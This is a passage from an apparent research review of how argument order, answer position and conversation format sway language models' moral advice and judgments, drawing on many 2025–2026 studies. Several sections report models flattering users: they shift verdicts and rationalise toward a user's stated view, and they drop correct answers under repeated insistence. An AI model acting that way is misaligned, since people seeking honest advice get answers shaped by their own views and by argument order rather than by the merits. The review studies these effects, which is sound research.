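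The recency is unsurprising because that task rewarded it, but the primacy is more interesting because repeating the whole list rewards every position equally. Primacy also appeared in an older kind of network that reads from left to right, but not in T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions. It therefore probably depends on left-to-right processing as well as on the task. *Attention sinks*, early tokens that attract a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning, also contributed to primacy in GPT-2 and Llama. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted them, primacy disappeared and the models got worse at recalling whole lists, but not at recalling the last few words.

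These results explain why position can matter, but they don't predict which of the shopper's arguments will persuade the model. The first token in a chat is usually a start marker or part of the developer's instructions, so even a strong bias toward that token doesn't necessarily help the first argument. An argument can also strongly influence how the model represents a later rebuttal without making the model agree with the argument.

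### Reversing two moral options

The most direct test with moral content asks a model which of two wrongs is worse, then asks again with the order reversed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each pair of principles, the model read two one-sentence violations, labelled Situation 1 and Situation 2, and answered with the number of the worse one.

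Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of violations of decreasing severity and presented each pair in both orders to five models, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers, so random sampling can't explain the differences. A set of choices gives a ranking if it is *transitive*. For example, if loyalty violations are worse than authority violations, and authority violations are worse than fairness violations, then loyalty violations must be worse than fairness violations. Only 36 of the 60 sets were transitive when an answer needed a probability of at least one half to count as the choice, and only 8 were when every choice needed a probability of at least 0.9.

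Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same result at one level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast at none.

The 87% figure is compatible with a fairly low flip rate on individual dilemmas, because a single reversed choice out of 21 is enough to change a ranking or create a violation. If 9% of choices reversed, independently of each other, about 86% of sets would change.

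In some sets, though, reversing the order changed nearly every choice. In Grok's fourth set, the original order produced this ranking, from most to least wrong: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty. The reversed order produced emotional care, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity. Of the 21 pairs, 18 switched order between the rankings, so in those pairs Grok favoured the same number whichever violation it stood for.

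When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. They regard the averaged ranking as an artifact of averaging. This seems fair for averaging over different violations, but averaging over the two orders is ordinary counterbalancing and may well recover a real preference that the effect of position had obscured.

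All five models answered without reasoning first, so the results might not hold for models that reason before answering. The design also can't separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the number 1, because the first slot was always numbered 1.

### A preferred word, slot or verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these influences for yes/no questions. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". If it says "no" to both, it might favour the word "no" or whichever option comes second. Printing the options in both orders distinguishes the two, because only a preference for position makes the model's answer change with the order. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Any preference for the approving answer that remains after all these swaps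 is a preference for the verdict itself, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

The study covered twenty moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course follows a simple weighing of costs and benefits and the other follows a moral rule. To measure where a model stood without any yes/no format, Huang had it rate both courses under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The difference between the average ratings is the model's stance θ, which runs from −1 (firmly for the rule) to 1 (firmly for the cost-benefit course). Huang then fitted the forced choices with

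P = σ((θ ± m)/s).

Here P is the probability of choosing the cost-benefit course, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The strength of the irrelevant pull is m, in the same units as the stance. If that pull is position and the model favours the first slot, the plus sign applies when the cost-benefit option comes first and the minus sign when it comes second. The value of s determines how sharply the model switches. When s is small, even a slight lean produces nearly the same answer every time.

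Suppose a model leans slightly toward buying the sweatshop goods, with θ = 0.1, m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. It recommends buying with probability σ(3) = 95% in one order and σ(−1) = 27% in the other. If its stance θ were 0.8, both probabilities would be above 99%, so the same pull would have almost no effect. Changing the order reverses the favoured answer only when the stance is weaker than the pull.

Every configuration was swayed by at least one irrelevant factor, but the effects differed a lot. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a word effect of −0.70, toward "no", and a position effect of −0.21, toward the second option. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed little effect on the yes/no comparison, at −0.08, but its verdict attachment of +0.42 was the largest in the study. An experimenter who compared only "approve" with "oppose" would have ranked Luna among the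 best and missed verdict attachment, its main problem.

The position effects had no common direction either. With yes/no options, both Google models favoured the first slot, while every sizable effect in a Claude model favoured the second. Changing the labels could reverse the direction within the same model. Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word effect persisted.

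A small average effect doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a small average effect even though its stance was close to neutral on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a pull would have shown up clearly. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three, so its firm views on the others could hide considerable pulls. This also helps interpret an order check in Huang and Zhang's work on pushback. Listing a verdict first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points on average across models, and in 83% of model-question combinations, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws. GPT-5 mini nevertheless showed order effects of up to 23 points on yes/no questions.

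Many of these problems seem to come from making models answer in a code. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify them. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of responses, and their decisions correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87). People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually get free text, so the word and slot effects may be smaller for them than for researchers who ask for "yes" or "no".

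### Moving arguments and evidence

The order of two answer options differs from the order of two arguments. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real attempts at persuasion, using pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and credit the replies that change it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Four models read both replies and had to name the more persuasive one.

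| Model | Correct when the winner came first | Correct when the winner came second | Average share of choices for the second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 82% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38% | 78% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 84% | 74% |

The last column follows from the other two, since a model that is wrong when the successful reply comes first has chosen the second reply. Content made some difference, as the models chose the second reply 12 to 19 points more often when it was the successful one. But a reply's position clearly mattered more than whether it had changed anyone's mind.

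These models are old, and their task was hard. Even in random order they were right only 56% to 60% of the time, so they must have rated many pairs as nearly equal. They also ran at temperature zero, where a slight preference for the second slot can decide every close call. And they were judging what would persuade someone else, not being persuaded themselves. Tennant and colleagues tested moral arguments aimed at the model's own advice and found only a weak order effect when both sides came in one message.

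Order had a smaller effect when newer models judged legal arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged between two parties whose arguments were written by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 11.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts. The model chose the first party 51.3% of the time, so it had no detectable preference for either position. The paper compares the changed verdicts with each model's consistency when it saw no arguments, and concludes that order mattered more than instability in almost all cases.

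For Gemini, this is doubtful. Without arguments, it gave its more common verdict in 89% or 92% of trials, depending on the setting. Two runs of a model with that consistency could disagree 8% to 20% of the time, depending on how many cases are close. The 11.2% falls inside that range, and the absence of a lean is also consistent with noise.

The most careful measurement of position comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, and ten experimental results. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral filler in a fixed order. The researchers put the strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They repeated this for 256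 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology.

They measured the difference in *decibans*, a logarithmic unit in which an increase of 10 multiplies the odds by 10 and an increase of 1 multiplies them by about 1.26. The table shows the model's belief when the strong result came first, minus its average belief when the result came in the three later positions. The last column shows what probability the model would give with the result first if the later average were 50%.

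| Model | Difference in decibans | Equivalent change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Four models showed primacy, two favored later positions, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect. Adding a reasoning trace shifted the effect toward later positions by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, a version of Qwen3 trained further to give accurate probabilities. In Ibis0, this turned a small primacy effect into a small preference for later positions.

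All of these effects are small, and a person would hardly notice most of them in an answer. But none of the nine fillers was nearly as strong as the strong result, so the test provides little evidence about two strong arguments that point in opposite directions. The summary figure can also hide part of the pattern. In Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong result had as much effect in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no difference.

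### Why no single direction holds

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of someone described by a list of adjectives when the favourable ones came first. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested for the same effect in three chatbots, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six adjectives, but one description started with the three positive ones and the other with the three negative ones.

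When GPT-4o saw both candidates together, it showed a primacy effect like that of Asch's subjects, choosing the candidate with the positive adjectives first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash split evenly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, pointing out that the candidates were identical. Hämäläinen then kept the adjectives and their orders the same but asked for a separate score from 1 to 5 for each candidate. GPT-4o now gave most pairs equal scores, but it showed a recency effect in the rest: the candidate with the negative adjectives first scored higher in 23% of pairs and lower in 9.5%. Claude and Gemini also favoured that candidate, by 17.5% to 5% and 59% to 1.5% respectively.

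The quality of the options can also reverse the order effect. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between CVs, or between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared options only within a level. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The level at which the preference switched varied. For colours, Claude favoured the first option only at the top level, while Llama did so at the top three. With three options, GPT-4o mini sometimes favoured the middle one, and at temperature zero it always chose it when the colours were from the second-lowest level.

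Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with some implicit standard and exaggerates the first difference. This would make a good first option look better than it is and a poor first option look worse. The explanation fits the results for pairs of options but not the preference for the middle option of three, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

The size of an order effect may vary even when its direction is stable. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on contradictory documents and found primacy in all ten conditions. The strength of the effect varied about fivefold with superficial changes of wording, such as replacing "is" with "represents". The paper also tested and rejected the explanation that the model was simply copying a repeated phrase from the first document.

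The way transformers handle position helps explain this variety. The causal mask favors the beginning of the input and position encodings can favor the end, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. Training on human text adds many different conventions about order. A model might have learned one habit from texts that compare two candidates and another from texts that score a single candidate. That is a guess, but it would explain why GPT-4o's order effect reversed when only the format changed. Whatever the cause, a primacy effect on one task is poor evidence that a model will show one on other tasks.

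### Breaking ties and reversing preferences

A model with no preference between two paint colours still has to pick one, and always picking the first does no harm. It is worse if the model prefers one colour but picks the other because of its position in the list. Asking once in each order can't distinguish these cases, because the model could pick the first option both times in either case.

Yin and colleagues distinguish weak preferences from indifference by raising the temperature so that the model's answers vary. They illustrate this with two options worth 5 and 5.1 to the model, and a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. At temperature zero, the first option always wins, because 5 + 0.2 is more than 5.1. Each option therefore wins half of the time across the two orders, and the model looks indifferent. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4, the better option wins 87.5% of the time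 when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. It wins 62.5% of the time overall, which reveals the preference.

They call a preference *robust* if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero, and *fragile* if order determines the choice at temperature zero but a preference appears at temperature one. If no preference appears at either temperature, they count the model as indifferent. In the colour experiment, order determined the choice at temperature zero for all twelve combinations of model and quality level. At temperature one, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference, so order often overrode a preference rather than just breaking a tie.

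However, Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so the experiment can't show how often order matters for an ordinary pair. When the options came from neighbouring quality levels, the models chose the better one significantly more often. In the worked example, the model gives up only 0.1 by choosing the worse option. Similarly, in Huang's formula, a pull of strength m can reverse only a stance weaker than m. But the pull can be strong enough to overturn a moderate lean, since Huang estimated word effects of about 0.4 on the stance scale for some models.

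Calling the order effect a tie-break understates its harm in moral advice. A shopper who has no idea whether to buy the goods probably asks because the reasons seem close. If the model is also close to neutral, either recommendation may be defensible, and the order hasn't made the advice worse. But a shopper who is told to buy doesn't learn that the order of the arguments decided the answer. The model could avoid most of this problem by saying the case was close, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

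## Arguments spread over several turns

Order effects are more consistent when arguments arrive in separate messages, with the model replying in between, than within a single message, where they are often small and have no common direction. The best evidence on moral questions is Google DeepMind's June 2026 study, the source of the shopper example. All four models it tested leaned toward whichever argument came last.

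### How the DeepMind study worked

Tennant and colleagues took 200 short dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection of moral cases for testing language models. Half are everyday problems, such as whether to confront a widowed uncle whose new romance coincides with a large inheritance. The other half are higher-risk situations that an AI agent might face. Each case has a scenario, a proposed action, and one argument for and one against the action. Reasonable people could disagree about the answer.

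In the single-turn version, the user describes the situation and gives both arguments in one message. The model replies, and the user asks, "So what do I do?" In the multi-turn version, the first message contains only one argument. The model replies, the user adds the other argument, the model replies again, and the user asks the same final question. The model generates its replies during the conversation, so they can differ depending on which argument comes first.

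The researchers ran each dilemma in both orders and both formats. They also varied whether the user stated a view (none, for or against) and what the user added before the final question (nothing, a relevant consideration, an irrelevant remark, or either of the last two in capital letters). This gave 60 conversations per dilemma, 12,000 per model and 48,000 across Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Capital letters made no difference.

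The models gave their advice in free text, which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on a nine-point scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means balanced advice ("if this, do it; if that, don't"), 0.5 means doing most of the action or a weaker version of it, and 0.75 means doing it as proposed. Two people checked a sample of 50 items per model. They agreed exactly with each other 94% of the time and with the judge 86% of the time. If the judge's scores are generally too high, the error cancels out when comparing two orders. But the judge was also one of the models tested, so comparisons between models are less reliable.

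### Recency between messages but not within one

Tennant and colleagues estimated how much each factor changed the odds that the advice scored above any given point on the scale. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. In the first two columns, a ratio above 1 indicates a recency effect. The last two columns show the effect of splitting the user's arguments over two messages without changing their order. In those columns, a ratio below 1 means that the split made the model less favourable to the action.

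| Model | Order effect in one message | Order effect in separate turns | Effect of splitting, argument against last | Effect of splitting, argument for last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.23 |

All four order effects across separate turns were statistically significant, while none of those within one message was. To illustrate the size, if a model scored above a given point on a dilemma half of the time with the opposing argument last, it would do so about 60% to 62% of the time with the supporting argument last.

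The single-message estimates also all lean slightly toward recency, so there may be a small effect that the study couldn't detect. But the order effect clearly differs between the formats. Letting it vary with the format improved the statistical model's fit by a χ² of 118.85 for one extra parameter, when 3.84 would have been significant at the 5% level.

The last two columns show that the pattern is asymmetrical. Splitting the arguments made every model significantly less favourable to the action when the objection came last, but made only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro significantly more favourable when the supporting argument came last. Claude gave more weight to a late objection but practically no more to a late supporting argument. Its numbers could equally mean that splitting made it more cautious in general, and that recency cancelled the extra caution when the supporting argument came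 last.

The lean toward the later argument appeared before the final question. When the models replied just after hearing both arguments, their multi-turn scores differed in the direction of recency in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The difference was significant in five combinations, none of which involved Claude.

In some cases, the second argument has more influence even though it contains little new information. The shopper's first message already mentions both the tight budget and the sweatshops, so the argument in the second message mostly repeats what the model knows. Recency here looks more like a response to emphasis than to new facts. In another case, a guest at a resort asks whether to expose the management's unethical practices. When the argument against comes first, the guest says only that they could go on enjoying their holiday. The model doesn't learn what the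 practices are until the next message, where the guest says that the management exploits local people and destroys the environment. Recency in this case could begin as a sensible reaction to new facts, although by the final question the model has the same facts in either order.

Tennant and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause may be a general weakness of transformers at keeping track of a changing state. That can't fully explain the effect, because the same arguments in the same sequence had little or no order effect when they came in one message. Splitting the arguments across turns must also matter, perhaps because of the model's replies or a learned habit of treating the user's latest message as the one to act on. Some evidence for the habit is that phrases like "this changes everything" were more common in multi-turn conversations, even when the user had added nothing beyond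 the two original arguments.

An experiment with scripted replies would help separate these explanations, and *BayesBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It uses the same kind of Reddit disputes as van Nuenen and Sachdeva. In one version, the model receives a dispute one aspect at a time, and its replies are all recorded as "Noted." In the other, it has a real conversation with a simulated user who reveals the same storyline. The test question comes after each step and is left out of the conversation's history, so answering it can't affect what follows.

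### Reversed verdicts and noise

Changing the order reversed the advice on whether to take the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 22%. Changing the format from single-turn to multi-turn reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.

These percentages probably include some noise. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used one fixed random seed per model, citing cost, but they acknowledge that the companies' models aren't fully deterministic even at these settings. Live conversations may make this worse, since a small random difference in the first reply becomes part of the transcript and can influence everything after it. The judge also adds some noise when a reply is close to the middle of the scale. Tennant and colleagues didn't report a baseline from rerunning identical conversations, so we can't tell whether order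 accounts for most of a 13% flip rate or only a little of it.

But noise can't explain why all four models leaned toward the last argument only when the arguments came in separate messages, so this result is much more reliable than the flip rates.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The conversations had at most five user turns and began with one argument on each side. A real discussion might go back and forth ten times, and the recency effect could then build up, or fade as the model settles on a view. The dilemmas were also close calls by design, so reversals should be rarer on questions with a clear answer. Newer models have replaced all four that were tested, so the effects in the table may no longer be the same size.

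The format of a conversation can also affect a model's answers when there are no opposing arguments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare dilemmas to 19 model configurations, asking the questions either in one continuous conversation or separately. When the models had to allocate treatment between two patients, they chose a random draw 83% of the time in the continuous conversation and 64% in the separate ones. The extra turns contained other questions and the models' answers. The result shows that a multi-turn format can shift a value position, but it doesn't show how a model weighs arguments.

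Splitting the information needed for a task over several messages can clearly harm performance when the task has a correct answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), and performance fell by up to 40%, according to Tennant and colleagues. The comparison with moral advice is loose, because a model that answers a coding request before it has all the requirements is likely to get something wrong, whereas a model can comment on one argument before receiving the other without saying anything false.

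### The user's own view

In two thirds of the conversations, the user stated a view early. The researchers fixed the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the user answered "I think I should" or "I think I should not", followed by the action. The conversation then continued as usual.

GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved toward the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. The shift reached 1.5 points on individual cases. Claude showed no significant shift.

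The justifications also shifted. In one conversation, the shopper said she thought she should buy the cheap goods and asked what Gemini 3.1 Pro thought. It finally advised her to buy them, giving as one reason that she already felt this was the most practical choice. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, meaning that a model adapts its reasoning as well as its verdict to the user's view. A judge model found more language that rationalised the user's view when the user had stated one, especially in the next reply. But it also flagged some such language when the user had stated no view, so the measure picks up a broader habit of reassuring people.

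The order of the arguments, which the user may not have thought about, affected the advice almost as much as her stated view did. Changing that view from "I should not" to "I should" multiplied the odds of more favourable advice by 1.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.61 for GPT-5.4 Pro. In multi-turn conversations, moving the supporting argument to last place multiplied the odds by 1.66, 1.55 and 1.64 respectively. Both effects come from the same statistical analysis, so they can be compared directly.

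Claude's results are the most informative. Its odds ratio was 1.02 for the user's view and 1.48 for order. If a model favours the last argument because it treats the order as a clue to what the user wants, I would expect it to respond at least as strongly when the user says what she wants. Claude didn't, so its recency effect probably has another cause. I would be more confident if the average didn't cover two different sets of dilemmas. In the AI-agent cases, Claude seemed to push back when the user opposed the action, so opposite reactions may have partly cancelled out in the average.

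The user always gave her view before the end of the discussion. If more recent views have more influence, as more recent arguments do, a user who waits until the end to give her view may have more influence than these figures show.

### Relevant and irrelevant additions

The study also tested whether the advice changed when it should. For each case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a new consideration against the advice the model had just given, usually a time limit or a physical obstacle. The shopper, for instance, learns that the event starts in ten minutes and that its main donor publicly boycotts the store.

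On the everyday dilemmas, adding a new consideration moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in the direction it supported, though Claude's advice moved by only up to 0.4. On the AI-agent dilemmas, Claude's advice moved only 0.15 points when the new consideration supported the action, but it still responded to new reasons against acting.

A small change in a model's position is not necessarily a fault. The resort guest added that armed guards search everyone who leaves the island, and asked whether to drop the idea of exposing the management. Claude answered that this was a reason to stay quiet for the next two hours, but not once home. That seems a better answer than a complete reversal, but it would score as less responsive.

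These considerations also always came after the two original arguments, so some of their effect could be due to recency. To test this, the researchers would have had to put the same considerations first in some conversations.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a comment on the weather, had almost no effect on average. The largest difference was 0.027 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 90% confidence intervals for all four models stayed within about 0.04 of zero. These differences are well below the 0.20 points that Tennant and colleagues used as their threshold for a negligible effect. That threshold is generous, since every average effect of the user's view would also have counted as negligible. An extra turn is therefore not enough to move the average advice in a particular direction, though it may still reverse individual verdicts.

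### How people revise a view step by step

Psychologists had already found a similar difference between formats in people. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the *belief-adjustment model*, which distinguishes two ways of asking for a judgment. In the *step-by-step* mode, people give a judgment after each piece of evidence, and in the *end-of-sequence* mode, they give one judgment after hearing all of it.

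Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in the step-by-step mode, people start from their current position and adjust it according to how strongly new evidence supports or contradicts it. The size of the adjustment also depends on the current position, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* as a contrast or surprise effect. When someone believes a claim more strongly, negative evidence lowers that belief more and positive evidence raises it less.

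A simple version can be written with two rules. Let v be the current view, from 0 (certainly don't) to 1 (certainly do). An argument for the action moves the view a fraction a of the way to 1, and an argument against it moves the view a fraction b of the way to 0:

after an argument for: new v = v + a(1 − v)

after an argument against: new v = v − bv

Suppose the shopper starts at 0.5 and each argument moves her view 40% of the way to 1 (buying) or 0 (not buying). If she hears the argument for buying first, she goes up to 0.7, and the sweatshop argument then takes her down to 0.42. In the other order, she goes down to 0.3 and then up to 0.58. She ends up on the side of whichever argument she heard last.

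The contrast effect causes the difference. The sweatshop argument lowers her view by 0.28 when she has just become fairly confident about buying, but by only 0.2 when she is undecided. The gap between the two final views is a × b, whatever her starting point. Here it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Two strong arguments therefore produce more recency than two weak ones. This agrees with *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), which found that recency effects were larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, and that the effects persisted even after participants received training.

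The rules also predict when order shouldn't matter. Two arguments for buying take the shopper from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.82, and even if one is stronger than the other, she reaches the same point in either order. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel found this pattern among auditors in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative. Mixed evidence produced an order effect in both of their experiments in the step-by-step mode, but in only one of the two in the end-of-sequence mode.

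According to Qiao and Lagnado in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in the end-of-sequence mode when the task is short and easy. When the task is complex, they expected recency in both modes, because people find it hard to hold all the evidence in mind and instead update piece by piece. A rival theory holds that people who judge at the end build a single story from the evidence, so order should matter little.

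Qiao and Lagnado had 159 people read a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who judged guilt after every piece put its probability at 67% on average when the prosecution's evidence came last, and at 48% when the defence's came last. Those who judged only after each set of four showed no significant order effect. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, and the order effect again disappeared.

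The people who judged the evidence piece by piece also came fairly close to Bayes' rule at each step, given their own estimates of the evidence's strength. Bayes' rule produces no order effect when strengths are fixed, so the recency effect may have come from those estimates, if the same piece of evidence seemed stronger after a run of evidence for the other side.

The DeepMind results look a lot like the human ones, with recency when a response is required at every step and little or none when all the arguments come at once. But a chat model processes every argument again each time it answers, so the memory limits that Hogarth and Einhorn used to explain recency in complex tasks don't apply in the same way. If a model has anything like a current position, it is the recommendation in the text of its last reply.

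The formats also differ somewhat. In the DeepMind study, each side had one argument, so responding after every argument was the same as responding after each side's whole case. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, participants who responded after each side's whole case showed no order effect. A test with four arguments per side could show whether the models' recency effect depends on replying to every argument or only on replying between the two sides.

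### When the question comes

*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) compares asking for a judgment during the evidence with asking only at the end. Across many language models, the timing of the question produced the opposite biases to those found in people, and the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. This counts against extending the belief-adjustment model from people to language models, because it would predict that timing changes the order effect in the same way for both.

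This is hard to reconcile with the human-like pattern in the DeepMind study. The difference may come from how the two tasks use questions. The shopper asks whether she should buy the goods in her first message, before she has finished giving the arguments, and asks what to do again at the end. The model gives advice whenever she writes, but she never asks it to report an updated belief in between. Models might form a judgment differently when asked for a rating than when continuing a conversation. Whatever the reason, it is safer to treat the belief-adjustment model as a description of the DeepMind results than as a theory of how language models update.

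Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested the effect of an intermediate judgment more directly. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. They varied the order of the two parts and whether the model also rated guilt after the first part. Legal professionals and laypeople had already judged the same cases and shown a strong recency effect.

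GPT-4o showed clear order effects. The intermediate rating also changed its final rating, but in a different way than it had for people. In earlier experiments, rating the first item made people rate a contrasting second item more extremely. GPT-5.2 showed the same kinds of effects, but weaker. This decrease is the opposite of the trend Cekinmez and colleagues report, so it is too early to say whether order effects grow or shrink as models improve.

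According to both studies, the timing of a judgment can matter. When someone uses a model to assess a case in stages, asking for a provisional verdict halfway through may change the final one, even if the request adds no evidence.

### Why the first of several appeals can matter most

Another multi-turn study seems to have found primacy. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, a test in which a user tries three times to change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about professional knowledge or safety. The user argues for a wrong answer if the model's first answer is right, and for the right answer if it is wrong. After each appeal, the researchers ask the original question again, but they don't keep this check in the conversation history.

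The first appeal usually had the largest effect and later ones added less, but the combined effect was often very large. GPT-4o answered 56% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and 27% after three misleading appeals. Llama 3.1 8B went from 37% to 1%. Across nine models, misleading appeals overturned an average of 79% of correct answers on knowledge questions and 52% on safety questions.

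The first of the three appeals moves the model furthest, which Tan and colleagues call a primacy effect. This doesn't show an order effect, because all three appeals argue for the same answer and the experiment doesn't compare the same appeals in different orders. The result is compatible with a later argument winning when the two sides conflict.

The rules from the shopper's example predict that either the first or the last argument can matter most, depending on whether the arguments agree. If three arguments in a row each move her view 40% of the way to 1, she goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.82 and about 0.89. The steps are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.07, and the first is the largest because she has furthest to go. If there is one argument on each side, the same rules make the last one decisive.

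A Bayesian would show the same shrinking steps without any order effect. If each of three independent arguments multiplies the odds by 3, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.9 and 0.96. The step sizes in a one-sided conversation therefore can't show whether order affects a model. Testing for that requires swapping the arguments, which is most informative when they are on opposite sides.

The design of DuET-PD gives two more reasons why later appeals overturn fewer answers. Each appeal begins by stating which answer is supposedly correct, so the second and third largely repeat the first. There is also a selection effect, because later appeals can only overturn correct answers that survived the earlier ones. If every appeal overturned 40% of the remaining correct answers, the first would overturn 40 out of 100, the second 24 and the third about 14, even though all three were equally effective.

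Much of the effect seems to have come from repeating the claim. On the seven smaller open models, repeating it three times with no argument overturned 76% of correct answers, slightly more than appeals that cited evidence (74%). On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, citing evidence overturned more answers than repetition did (41% compared with 32%). These models are old, and most of the questions have a factual answer, so the results are weak evidence of how current models respond to moral arguments. They are still a reason to be careful about crediting arguments for changed answers in multi-turn experiments, since part of the change can be a response to a user who keeps insisting.

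Training can remove this weakness but create another. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting misleading appeals, after which such appeals overturned under 1% of its correct safety answers, down from 94%. But it also accepted only 1% of valid corrections, down from 72%. A second version, trained to resist misleading appeals and accept valid ones, abandoned 14% of its correct answers and accepted 70% of valid corrections. The first version would probably show hardly any order effect, because the user's arguments rarely change its answers.

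The position of a message in a conversation doesn't always matter. *AMEL* (2026) studied how a history of positive or negative exchanges biases a model's later judgments. The biased turns had about the same effect whether they were at the start of the conversation, at the end or spread throughout. The shopper's rules would also give this result if the other turns were neutral. The recency effect in the DeepMind study may therefore depend on the two messages conflicting, not only on one being closer to the final question.

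## How the model's own earlier answers shape later ones

When arguments arrive in separate messages, their order can affect the verdict in two ways. An argument may count for more because of its place in the conversation, and the model's reply to it becomes part of the input for every later argument.

A model's earlier answer can shape later ones only if it is in the text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to "secretly choose" one of ten options. When the transcript contained no choice, the model's later answers varied across all ten options when the question was repeated. When the transcript did contain a choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The model's later stated preference also matched a choice it had already made in about 99% of cases. A preference stated after a choice may follow from the choice,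 so it is weak evidence of why the model chose as it did.

### Sticking to a visible answer

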